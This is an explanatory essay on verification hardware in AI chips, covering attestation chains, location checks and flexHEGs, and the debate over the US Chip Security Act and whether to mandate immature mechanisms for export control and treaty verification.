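# Risks of rushing immature verification hardware into AI chips

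## What verification hardware in AI chips is, and what the objection says

Verification hardware in AI chips consists of features, built into a chip's circuits or low-level software, that let an outside party check whether the chip is genuine, what software controls it, roughly where it is, or what it has computed. AI chips are specialised processors that data centres use in their thousands to train and run large AI models. The US company Nvidia leads the market. Governments that restrict chip exports want these features so that they can detect chips that have gone where they are not allowed. Researchers who study possible treaties on AI want them so that rival states could check on each other. Some of the technology already ships in commercial chips, where it protects cloud customers' data. The dispute is about whether, and how soon, to use it for the harder tasks of enforcing export controls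 and verifying treaties.

Verification is hard because a data centre's computations are difficult to observe from outside. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that a state can track a rival's investment in chips and electricity in broad terms on its own, but cannot reliably learn the details of the computations. Spies and hackers may sometimes discover them, but cannot guarantee continuous monitoring of every site. The same racks could train a permitted model one week and a prohibited one the next. Writers on the subject call the party whose compliance is being checked the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier.

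Chips attract attention because they are physical objects that come from particular factories and can be counted, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisory board, lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, and judges that methods for reading the inner workings of AI models are not yet good enough to reassure another party. Ordinary monitoring software would not help much either, since the server's owner could rewrite it. For this reason, *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues for building verification into the hardware. It adds that purely cryptographic proofs of what a computer did still require far too much computation to be used for AI.

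An on-chip mechanism is a feature built into the AI chip's silicon or firmware. An off-chip mechanism is a separate device that monitors AI chips from outside, such as one attached to the network cables.

### The parts

Silicon is the chip's physical circuitry, which cannot be changed after manufacture. Firmware is low-level software, stored on the device, that starts and controls the chip. The manufacturer can usually replace firmware after sale, except for a small amount in read-only memory, which is as permanent as the circuitry.

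The security features use ordinary cryptography, namely hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes. A digital signature is made with a private key. Whoever holds that key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The root of trust is the part of the chip, with its secret key, that all the chip's other security claims depend on. *CoVE* (2023), a design for protected computing on the open RISC-V family of processors, uses the usual chain of measurements. The chain starts at the root of trust, and each layer of software measures the next by taking its hash. Secure boot uses such a chain to stop the chip from running system software that the approving party, normally the manufacturer, has not signed. In attestation, the chip uses the chain to produce a signed statement about its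 identity, firmware or configuration, which a remote party can check.

Confidential computing is meant to hide and guard a computation, even from the machine's owner, by running it in a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection covers prompts, outputs and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), both in memory and on the links between processors, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a Verifier could use confidential computing to run a secret test on a Prover's secret model and learn only the result. Researchers have broken several versions of this protection.

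All of this assumes that nobody has physically interfered with the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of protection against tampering. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector quickly see that someone has interfered with it, but does not prevent the interference. Some relevant attackers, but not all, cannot afford to defeat a tamper-resistant device. No relevant attacker could afford to defeat a tamper-proof one. A device may also respond to tampering, for instance by erasing its keys when someone opens the case.

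### One attestation, from the factory to the check

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of how an AI chip attests. Nvidia has published only an outline of the process for its H100, a widely used data-centre chip. The researchers, who are outside Nvidia, intercepted traffic between the H100's software and its internal processors and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents.

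The chain begins when the manufacturer burns a secret Device Identity Key into fuses on the silicon. Each chip gets a different key, which only one security processor on the chip can read. Nvidia signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia product. The Verifier must trust that nobody copied the key on its way into the chip, that the surrounding circuits contain no hidden way to read it, and that Nvidia guards its own signing keys. O'Gara and colleagues propose having each device generate its keys internally to reduce the opportunities for theft.

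When the chip powers on, it first runs code stored in permanent memory. This code starts a sequence in which the chip checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The Verifier must trust the permanent code, which nobody can edit later. It must also trust that the signed firmware has no exploitable mistakes, because a signature shows only who approved it.

The chip then combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. Different firmware would yield a different key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, so anything the attestation key signs can be traced to this particular chip. The Verifier has to trust that the chip measures what it actually runs.

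The checking software then collects a chain of five certificates, from the one for the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It discards the machine's copy of the root certificate and uses its own, because a corrupted driver could have supplied a false one. It verifies each signature and uses an Nvidia online service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. At this stage the Verifier relies on that service and on a second manufacturer, because the checking software runs in a protected area of the server's main processor, which comes from Intel or AMD and needs its own attestation.

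The software requests the report itself only after that. The report holds 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings, all signed with the attestation key. The software checks the signature, downloads Nvidia's signed list of the values that correct firmware should produce, and compares the two. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state. Finally, anyone relying on the result has to trust the list and whoever decided that the firmware on it was sound.

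Commercial systems already act on such results. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a cloud service in which a key server releases the key to an encrypted disk only if the measurements match, so a machine with altered start-up software cannot open the disk.

A successful attestation shows that a genuine chip is running known firmware. It does not show whether the chip's work complies with a treaty or, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes, where the chip is. To verify location, servers at known places send the chip a signal and time its signed reply. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the owner can extract the private key and load it onto another chip, the second chip can reply from wherever the first is supposed to be.

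Nearly every step in the chain requires trusting the manufacturer. That may be acceptable to a bank renting chips, but it may not be to a government that is checking a rival or being asked to accept a rival's chips. The design is also opaque. With the H100's protection switched on, Gu and colleagues could still read non-zero values from 1,042 of about four million control fields, and no public document explains what most such fields do.

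The other feature is that Nvidia's protection is designed against a hostile machine owner who can reflash firmware or pull the chip out of its slot, but not against an attacker who opens the package and probes the circuits. Cloud customers can accept that exclusion, but in treaty verification the owner may be a state with laboratories and a strong reason to cheat.

### The hurry and the objection to it

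Some people think there is limited time to act. O'Gara and colleagues describe a supply chain with very few firms at its critical points: Nvidia in design, the Taiwanese company TSMC in fabrication, and the Dutch company ASML in manufacturing equipment. While this concentration lasts, a handful of governments could get a feature into almost every advanced chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that hardening existing features would take 18 months to four years. Harack and colleagues expect that chips with a new mechanism would then need several years to become a meaningful share of the world's stock. Meanwhile, factories are producing growing numbers of chips without such mechanisms.

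The objection accepts that time may be short and draws the opposite lesson from it. The US chip industry's trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, gave a compact version in March 2026 when it opposed the Chip Security Act, a US bill that began with a 180-day deadline for location verification, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. "Rushing to legislate complex, costly, and unproven security features", SIA (2026) warned, could undermine worldwide trust in American chips. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

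1. Urgency shortens testing.
2. Mechanisms that have had too little testing carry flaws.
3. Flaws in chips are hard to remove once the chips are in use.
4. A visible failure makes buyers and governments less willing to accept later, better designs.
5. Acting early can therefore lose more than it gains.

Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and small controllers that draw little power. AI chips draw hundreds of watts and need heavy cooling, and O'Gara and colleagues report that nobody has extensively tested the existing protections on them. Baker and colleagues add that even without a mandate, companies face commercial pressure to leave security flaws unfixed, because fixing one can delay a product. A legal deadline would add to that pressure.

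It seems obvious that weakly tested mechanisms have flaws, but certified ones can have them too, which is awkward for both sides. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who in 2020 broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Certification evidently did not catch the flaw, so more time alone is not enough to support the objection. The extra time would have to go into hostile testing that finds such flaws.

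The standard example of a hardware flaw that is hard to remove is the faulty division circuit in Intel's Pentium processor. No software patch could fix it, and Harvard Edge's *Week 13* (2024), a university course blog, puts the cost to Intel in 1994 at $475 million. For AI chips, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This part of the argument applies most strongly to mechanisms built into the silicon. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that a software update could add location checks based on signal timing to chips. If so, a later update could presumably correct many mistakes in those checks too.

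The claim about lasting damage relies on the example of the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip from the US National Security Agency with a built-in way for the government to listen in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says that only one commercial phone ever included it. O'Gara and colleagues expect similar-sounding proposals to meet the same suspicion. But people objected to the Clipper chip's purpose as well as its technical weaknesses, so it is poor evidence of how much haste alone damages a good idea.

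Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because it is a comparison. A flawed mechanism might be better than none if chips without one would do great harm in the meantime.

The objection concerns four possible harms. Most accounts begin with exploitable flaws, which could let a Prover forge reports or let an outsider spy on a data centre or disrupt it. Because chips of one design are alike, a single flaw could also defeat every device of that design, which is known as a class break. The second harm is slower performance and higher cost. Extra encryption can slow a chip down, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a false-alarm rate too small to notice on one chip could interrupt work across a cluster of thousands. The third is a premature standard, an early design that persists because laws, contracts and factories have adapted to it. The industry group TechNet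 has this in mind when it asks for "Standards Before Statutes". The fourth is lost trust. Foreign customers may stop trusting the chips, which is the SIA's concern, and governments may stop trusting verification, which would matter more to anyone hoping for a treaty.

People often confuse this objection with two others. One is that such hardware should never exist. Nvidia's slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." is an example, as is the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's long-standing opposition to back doors in encryption. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill does not require kill switches and that a documented timing check is not a back door. This dispute is about what the feature is, so testing would not settle it.

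The other view is that such hardware can never work against an owner who controls the building. Harack and colleagues give this view some support by noting that nobody can inspect the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a forum post defending protected hardware, answers that many past failures reflect weak demand. It argues that Intel once included a defence against the replay of old memory contents but removed it because it slowed the chip.

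The objections differ in what five more years of testing would change. For people who oppose the hardware on principle, a better-tested version may be worse, because it would be harder to escape. People who think it can never work would consider the five years wasted. Only those who object to haste see value in delay, so only they have to say what should happen during it. In practice, the objections can overlap. The SIA's statement calls the proposed mechanisms "untested, and potentially infeasible", and testing them could show that they are indeed infeasible.

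## The case for building verification hardware now

Most people who want early adoption of verification features in AI chips accept that the first versions will have flaws, but think waiting would be worse. They argue that chips sold without the features stay in use for years, and that even an imperfect mechanism makes cheating riskier and more expensive. Some add that hardware matures only once people deploy and attack it, and that calls for further study can be a way to stall. Few make all four arguments, and several want a research programme before any law.

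### Chips already sold stay in use

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least ready. Drawing on CNAS's estimates, Ansari allows 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread widely enough. On that schedule, if work began in January 2027, the chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated than it is now.

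Older chips would also keep running for years with limited guarantees or none, even after chips with verification hardware went on sale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes this point about flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), a proposal to seal each AI chip in a tamper-protected enclosure with a second processor that checks or enforces agreed rules.

A treaty would have to deal with those older chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. The paper argues that inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, if they could follow every new chip from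 the factory to a monitored site. Until such tracking starts, that search keeps getting larger. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous training runs come to need less hardware, because a small data centre looks much like any other building.

This is a good reason to start tracking chips, but a weaker reason to start adding circuits to them, since a register that traces each chip to a known data centre would serve much of the same purpose. The case for adding circuits now is weaker still if they can be retrofitted. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could probably design and test one form of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If they are right, chips sold without the feature today could still get it later. The argument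 is strongest for features that have to be in the silicon from the start.

### Hardware improves in use

An early memo on the flexHEG idea, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set the standard that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without destroying the chip. The memo anticipated convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari still described the framework as at an early design stage.

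By 2025, proponents of verification hardware had relaxed their security standard. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, write that early versions "may need to compromise on security". They argue that the original vision, in which chips enforce the rules without reporting to anyone, needs a nearly flawless device, and they find it implausible that anyone could justify so much trust in a technology before it had been widely used.

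One proposed path begins with existing confidential computing and a custom network card that monitors a whole server or a small group of servers. Locks, seals and cameras might provide physical protection. Companies would adopt these systems mainly to protect their models from theft, and using them would reveal major flaws. Governments could then require the design for certain uses, such as data centres in less trusted countries that hold export-controlled models. If states later agreed to regulate AI together, they would use the existing systems as a stopgap, since these had already been tested. Their experts would review the design together only at that point, and would take sample components apart to check that they matched it.

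CNAS (2025) makes a similar but more modest argument, recommending that chip designers add location verification in software, partly for the data this would produce.

Experience with the chips now on the market casts doubt on learning by deployment. Companies have installed millions of these chips, yet Baker and colleagues report that the makers of most high-performance chips, including AI chips, appear to neglect basic security practices such as inviting leading outside experts to attack the design. Selling the chips evidently did not lead to that testing. Petrie and his co-authors hope that experts will attack the verification components once governments start requiring them. Manufacturers can learn from deployment only if skilled people attack the product and the manufacturers have a reason to fix the flaws found.

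### Further study as a way of stalling

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that industry bodies including the SIA and TechNet have asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, calls the trade associations' position a Catch-22. They want location checks "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, but they oppose the law that would bring about that deployment. The group adds that chip companies profit from every sale wherever the chip ends up, and that smugglers took an estimated 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

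The CAIS Action Fund disputes the charge that the technology is infeasible, saying that Nvidia itself has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already work on H100 chips. A later report, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), supports this. It relays an *MIT Technology Review* interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

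Nvidia's public statement is narrower than it sounds, though. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) quotes the company describing a system that sends "limited telemetry", including location. A chip can easily report its location when its owner is honest. Making that report reliable is much harder when the owner is trying to deceive the people reading it, and Nvidia's statement does not show whether this is possible.

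The CAIS Action Fund argues that a software update for location checks would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities, because the checks would use attestation features that chips already have. That seems right, but the update would still add code that responds to outside signals, and such code can have bugs.

The Catch-22 is real if the only choices are worldwide deployment and no deployment. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an option between the two for policymakers who decide to go ahead. Regulators would require companies to verify locations but at first let each company choose and test its own method. After a testing period, the regulator could mandate the methods that had worked best or leave the choice open. This would be hard to call stalling, since companies would have to start verifying locations from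 the beginning.

### What the advocates ask for

The most urgent argument for new hardware comes from Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who also co-wrote the flexHEG report. In an essay for the Institute for Progress, they write that data centres built over the next few years will contain most future AI hardware, and that the market will not develop verification features in time to include them. They propose a three-year, publicly backed research programme costing about $30 million, rather than asking Congress to mandate hardware that nobody has built. The programme would work in the open and aim for a mature prototype, which industry would then turn into a product. This schedule partly conflicts with their argument about timing, because a programme that began in 2027 would deliver its prototype in 2030, after much of that construction.

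In the full flexHEG report, Petrie and colleagues also put research first and want it to begin as soon as possible. They go further in suggesting that export rules could create demand by requiring location verification and, in untrusted jurisdictions, a tamper response that wipes a chip's memory or even disables it. They concede that states that trust each other enough may manage with simpler methods. Scher and Thiergart list flexHEGs among the mechanisms whose development must start early, but warn that most verification methods need years of research. They say physical inspections can often substitute in the meantime.

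The CAIS Action Fund wants a law now. It defends a location check on existing chips, with on-site audits as an alternative for data centres cut off from the internet.

Laiba Rehman is the most impatient of the group. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the amended bill allows a year for the first mechanisms and perhaps four for improved ones, which is longer than she expects the world to have before AI becomes dangerous. She wants the US Commerce Department to move well ahead of those deadlines. Rehman says she has no legal background and that the post is "not deeply researched", but she quotes the bill's text closely. The first deadline covers only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, so meeting it sooner would mostly mean earlier inspections and software checks. Her other main request is for inspections at random times, which need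 no chip technology. She argues that people who know when the auditors are coming can move the evidence.

### Whether an imperfect mechanism beats none

All of these proposals would deploy imperfect verification mechanisms before better ones exist. Whether that helps depends heavily on who is trying to cheat.

There is a good case for using verification hardware against smuggling, as Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the CSET report, explains in an interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. A location check gives investigators leads by flagging chips that are not where they should be, and it forces smugglers to spend money on evading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, cannot expect to stop every shipment. It aims to break up large smuggling rings, so a check that catches only some shipments is still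 useful. One estimate is that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated over 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them. He says the amount of smuggling a check would deter is "unknowable".

Crude interference with the check may also expose a smuggler. Slowing down a chip's replies makes it look as though the chip could be almost anywhere, and AI Frontiers points out that this would itself be suspicious.

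Some smugglers are better funded, however. CNAS (2023) thought that independent entrepreneurs drove most of the trade at the time, and guessed that it would bring hundreds of chips into China that year, or at most a few thousand. By September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, was tracing the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer. A business of that size might be able to afford the laboratory work needed to extract a chip's secret key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes removing the dependence on that key by recognising each chip from its physical characteristics. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests.

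If a smuggler secretly defeats the check, BIS may be little worse off than before, provided that it has not approved more exports because of the check. But it might well do so. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that the US could allow more chip exports once it could verify where the chips were. If officials approved sales to risky destinations because they trusted a broken check, more chips could be diverted than if there had been no check.

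Treaty verification is harder. Ansari distinguishes commercial evaders, well-funded criminals or other non-state groups, and states. Against the first two, a mechanism is adequate if cheating costs more than complying. A state may be willing to spend almost any amount, so the aim becomes making sure that tampering leaves traces for inspectors to find. The Verifier still has some advantage because a violation needs thousands of chips, and opening and altering them one at a time is impractical. Ansari worries more about a back door that someone inserts during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

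A hidden break in a verification mechanism could make a Verifier too confident that its rival is complying. Suppose the Verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and that a working mechanism would catch 90% of cheating and never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the Verifier should lower its estimate to about 2%. But if the rival has secretly broken the mechanism, the report will be clean whether or not the rival is cheating, so it provides no evidence and the estimate should have stayed at 20% or higher. A Verifier that allowed a 50% chance that the mechanism was broken would lower its estimate only to about 12%.

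The sceptical Verifier loses little by having the mechanism, because it knows how little a clean report proves. The trusting one could end up worse off than with no mechanism if it acts on the 2%, for instance by cutting back its inspections or intelligence work, or by holding back its own AI programme. Ansari adds that a false sense of security could delay the development of better alternatives.

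Petrie and colleagues would guard against this by keeping several sources of evidence. They argue that a mechanism states do not fully trust can still add some confidence alongside other signals, and they would back up the early systems with inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary espionage. This is a reasonable answer, but it gives up part of the original appeal. The 2024 flexHEG memo had promised to make chip registries and human inspections unnecessary. A year later, the flexHEG report said that early versions would likely need occasional inspections in practice, and that inspectors would need a registry to know where to go.

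## The case against requiring it before it is proven

An imperfect verification mechanism also affects chip owners who have nothing to hide. Opponents of a mandate argue that hospitals, companies and armies would bear the risk of any flaw, even if the mechanism never caught a smuggler. They want evidence that a mechanism is safe and works before the law requires it.

Opponents of an early requirement have been losing ground in Washington. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills to tighten controls on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Members of his committee want those measures in the annual defence bill, and Congress is considering adding the Chip Security Act to it as well.

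### What the opponents argue

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Early that month, John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), said that the chip makers he represents oppose smuggling, but that SIA "cannot support blanket mandates" for new and untested on-chip mechanisms. That wording leaves room for voluntary features, a narrower mandate, or a mandate that follows testing. Neuffer did not explain how a flawed mechanism would hurt anyone, or how much testing would satisfy SIA's members.

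In its analysis of the 2025 version of the bill, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law explained that American and allied institutions buy the same chips as everyone else, so a flaw in the location feature would expose them too. An attacker might learn where chips sit in military, government and infrastructure systems. Worse, the attacker might use the feature to break in and disrupt the chips or shut them down. The Center warned that lives could be at risk if health care or safety systems depended on those chips and had no fallback.

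The Center also doubts that the feature would work. It says that owners can easily fake some kinds of location report, and that signal timing is often too unreliable to pinpoint a chip. Even a correct location may not help BIS much, since a server in Singapore could belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company. The objection about timing matters less than it seems, because officials mainly need to know which country a chip is in, and CAIS Action Fund puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles. The objection about ownership is stronger, because no location check can show who is using a chip.

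Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) argues that secure systems have several layers of protection so that no single failure can bring them down, whereas a kill switch is a deliberate single point of failure. It calls such a switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) adds that users can turn software off, unlike a back door hard-coded into the chip. Nvidia's post does, however, support monitoring software that customers know about and agree to.

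The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents cloud companies and AI developers as well as hardware makers, worries more about sales. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI's Mike Flynn concedes that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are. He objects to the government requiring it, because foreign buyers would see that as a sign of growing US government control and Chinese companies would advertise their products as free of tracking. Flynn calls allies' worries about American technology unfounded. But if buyers worry without good reason, more testing may not reassure them, so his argument counts against a later mandate too.

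### How a mechanism could make chips less secure

Some steps of the security argument apply only to features that can disable a chip or slow it down, so they don't apply to a location check, which only reports where the chip is.

The first risk comes from the extra code and keys that verification hardware needs. Bugs in the code that answers location signals are especially dangerous because an attacker can choose the signals it receives. A stolen signing key would let someone forge a chip's location, which would mislead the Verifier but would not stop the owner from using the chip.

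A disabling feature needs another key to authorise shutdowns. Anyone who stole it, or who bribed or legally compelled the people guarding it, could turn off chips without finding a bug. Some designs without a shutdown command can still fail in a similar way. The Center cites a 2024 proposal from RAND, a US research organisation, for licences that let a chip do a limited amount of processing before the owner has to renew them. An attacker who blocked the renewals could stop the chip.

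Both kinds of feature enlarge the attack surface, which is every place where an outsider can feed data or commands into a system. A data centre deliberately kept off the internet would have to open a connection to answer location signals, although the bill would let such sites use audits instead.

The attack surface also extends beyond the chip. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, and having a certified third party run the servers that send the signals and collect the results. This would help with enforcement, because chips change hands. But it would also create a list of the intended locations of many advanced chips, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal. The CAIS Action Fund responds to privacy concerns by saying companies would keep the location data and tell the government only about credible evidence of diversion or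 tampering. That limits what the government sees, but hackers can steal data from companies too.

A serious bug in location software may give an attacker whatever powers the software has on the machine, even if the software is designed only to report. The CAIS Action Fund's statement that location software "couldn't alter performance or disable operations" is true of the software working as intended. If the location code ran inside the chip's most privileged firmware, a bug might let the attacker halt the chip, but the same bug would let the attacker do much less if the code ran as an ordinary program with few permissions and relied on the chip's existing attestation firmware for signatures. The Center's worst case therefore depends heavily on where engineers put the code, which neither the Center nor the CAIS Action Fund discusses.

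When many chips share a design, a single flaw can also affect all of them. Suppose a new feature is built into a million chips and has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker take over a chip. If every chip had its own independent design, about 10,000 would be vulnerable, scattered among many owners. With one shared design, there is a 99% chance that none are vulnerable and a 1% chance that all million are. The expected number of vulnerable chips is the same, but the shared design is more dangerous because an organisation's backup system would probably fail together with its main one. Such a flaw in a reporting feature might only leak or falsify locations, but in a disabling feature it could cause outages in many countries at once.

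AI chips already share designs and firmware, so they face this risk even without a new feature, and a mandate would add to it. Opponents tend to exaggerate how many kinds of equipment a mandate would affect. Nvidia lists MRI machines, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and casino machines among the things that use its processors, but the bill covers only advanced chips in certain export-control categories, and a casino machine is unlikely to contain one. A hospital is more likely to depend on such chips indirectly, through AI services that run in a data centre. If those services failed, the hospital could suffer badly, but its scanners would probably keep working.

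Finally, the Center expects rules on chip security to change as technology advances, while chips already in use could retain the weaknesses of earlier mechanisms. Any flaw in the silicon would remain, as would flaws in firmware once the manufacturer stops updating it. Security teams already struggle with products that have reached the end of their supported life. Regulators could tell owners to remove a reporting feature in software and go back to inspections, but owners could not remove a disabling circuit.

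Overall, the argument is much stronger against features that can disable a chip than against location checks in software. The objection to disabling features is also less about haste, because testing can find bugs in a shutdown mechanism, but someone would still hold the shutdown key even if the mechanism were flawless.

### Whether reporting would lead to disabling

The Center's case depends on a connection between the two kinds of feature. The 2025 Senate bill directed the Commerce and Defense departments to study ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips function. The Center concluded that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. This overstates the provision, which called for a study of such features but did not require them. The CAIS Action Fund also quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be read as requiring kill switches.

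The worry about later laws is more reasonable, and the best evidence for it comes from one of the bill's supporters. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he was planning a bill to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 he said he would introduce legislation in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. ITI similarly objects that the March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act raises the possibility of "workload verification", meaning checks on what customers compute.

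Congress would have to pass another law before it could require Foster's licences, and opponents could fight that law on its merits. But a working system for contacting every exported chip would make the licences easier to impose. People who would accept location checks but nothing more have some reason to ask for firm legal limits now.

### The speakers' interests

Everyone in this dispute has something at stake. SIA's members sell chips and would have to build and maintain the mechanisms. The CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, whom it calls the White House's AI czar, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. Nvidia, an SIA member, has been under particular pressure. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of spending years raising his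 company's profits at the expense of national security.

ITI's cloud members would have to reassure customers who feared that the US government was watching their work. The Center is a policy group, but it has links with industry. Its website carries submissions by the Cybersecurity Coalition, which joined SIA in July 2025 to urge a House committee to consider alternatives to the bill. On the other side, the CAIS Action Fund campaigns for the bill and Foster co-sponsors it.

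These interests are a reason to check the claims. Independent engineers can judge whether a proposed design enlarges the attack surface, but they are less able to judge what Nvidia could build into its own chips, and how quickly. That is why Foster's report of what the company told him in private attracted attention.

### What Nvidia says it can do, and what it now requires

Foster, a former particle physicist who designed several computer chips, is better qualified than most politicians to discuss the subject. He told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed to track them, and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

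Foster later said that Nvidia had privately told him the bill's tracking measures were feasible, but he is the only source for this claim. *MIT Technology Review* published his account on 12 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) repeats the magazine's observation that the private remark went further than anything Nvidia had said in public. Foster also said he never asked why the company was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

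Foster's account, if accurate, weakens SIA's claim that the mechanisms are "potentially infeasible", but not the claim that they are untested. The bill would let companies comply through site inspections or written assurances as well as through signal timing, so Nvidia's representatives could have meant that the company can satisfy the bill, without meaning that signal timing would work against a determined smuggler. A company may also be able to build a feature that turns out to be insecure.

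Supporters of the bill have a better reply, which is that Nvidia already sells attestation and, as the CAIS Action Fund points out, large cloud providers already use it. The chips therefore already contain much of the extra code and many of the extra keys cited in the security argument, and Nvidia evidently considers them safe enough to sell. A location check would add the timing code, the outside servers and the records they keep.

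Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the US, which are newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool uses server data and communication delays to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The announcement came a day before Huang was due to face Congress, and Bloomberg described it as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

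In 2025, Nvidia defended software features by arguing that they were optional and under the user's control. Fleet Intelligence is still software, but for these customers it will no longer be optional. Nvidia can hardly argue now that a software location check is too dangerous to require. It can still object to Congress choosing the method, or to anything built permanently into the chip.

The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, far more than a laboratory prototype would, but only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate. Until now, its users were presumably customers who had chosen to install it, which smugglers would not have done. Their experience can show that the tool is reliable, but not how well it stands up to a dishonest owner. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia would not elaborate when Reuters asked whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

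CSET's researchers think location verification is affordable and would help enforcement, but they say its "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. Nvidia's 2025 post suggests that a mechanism might count as proven after rigorous internal testing, independent validation and compliance with global cybersecurity standards. If Nvidia applied that standard to Fleet Intelligence, it would invite outside experts to attack the tool before making customers install it. Congress could demand the same of any method it makes compulsory.

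## The case for starting with a few simple features

Features that only report on a chip carry less risk than features that can disable it. Some researchers want governments to begin with features that engineers can already build. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* offers policymakers options that could be in use within about a year. Ansari thinks governments should fund research into the less developed mechanisms rather than pass laws that assume they exist, because unenforceable mandates damage a regulator's credibility.

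### From identifying a chip to switching it off

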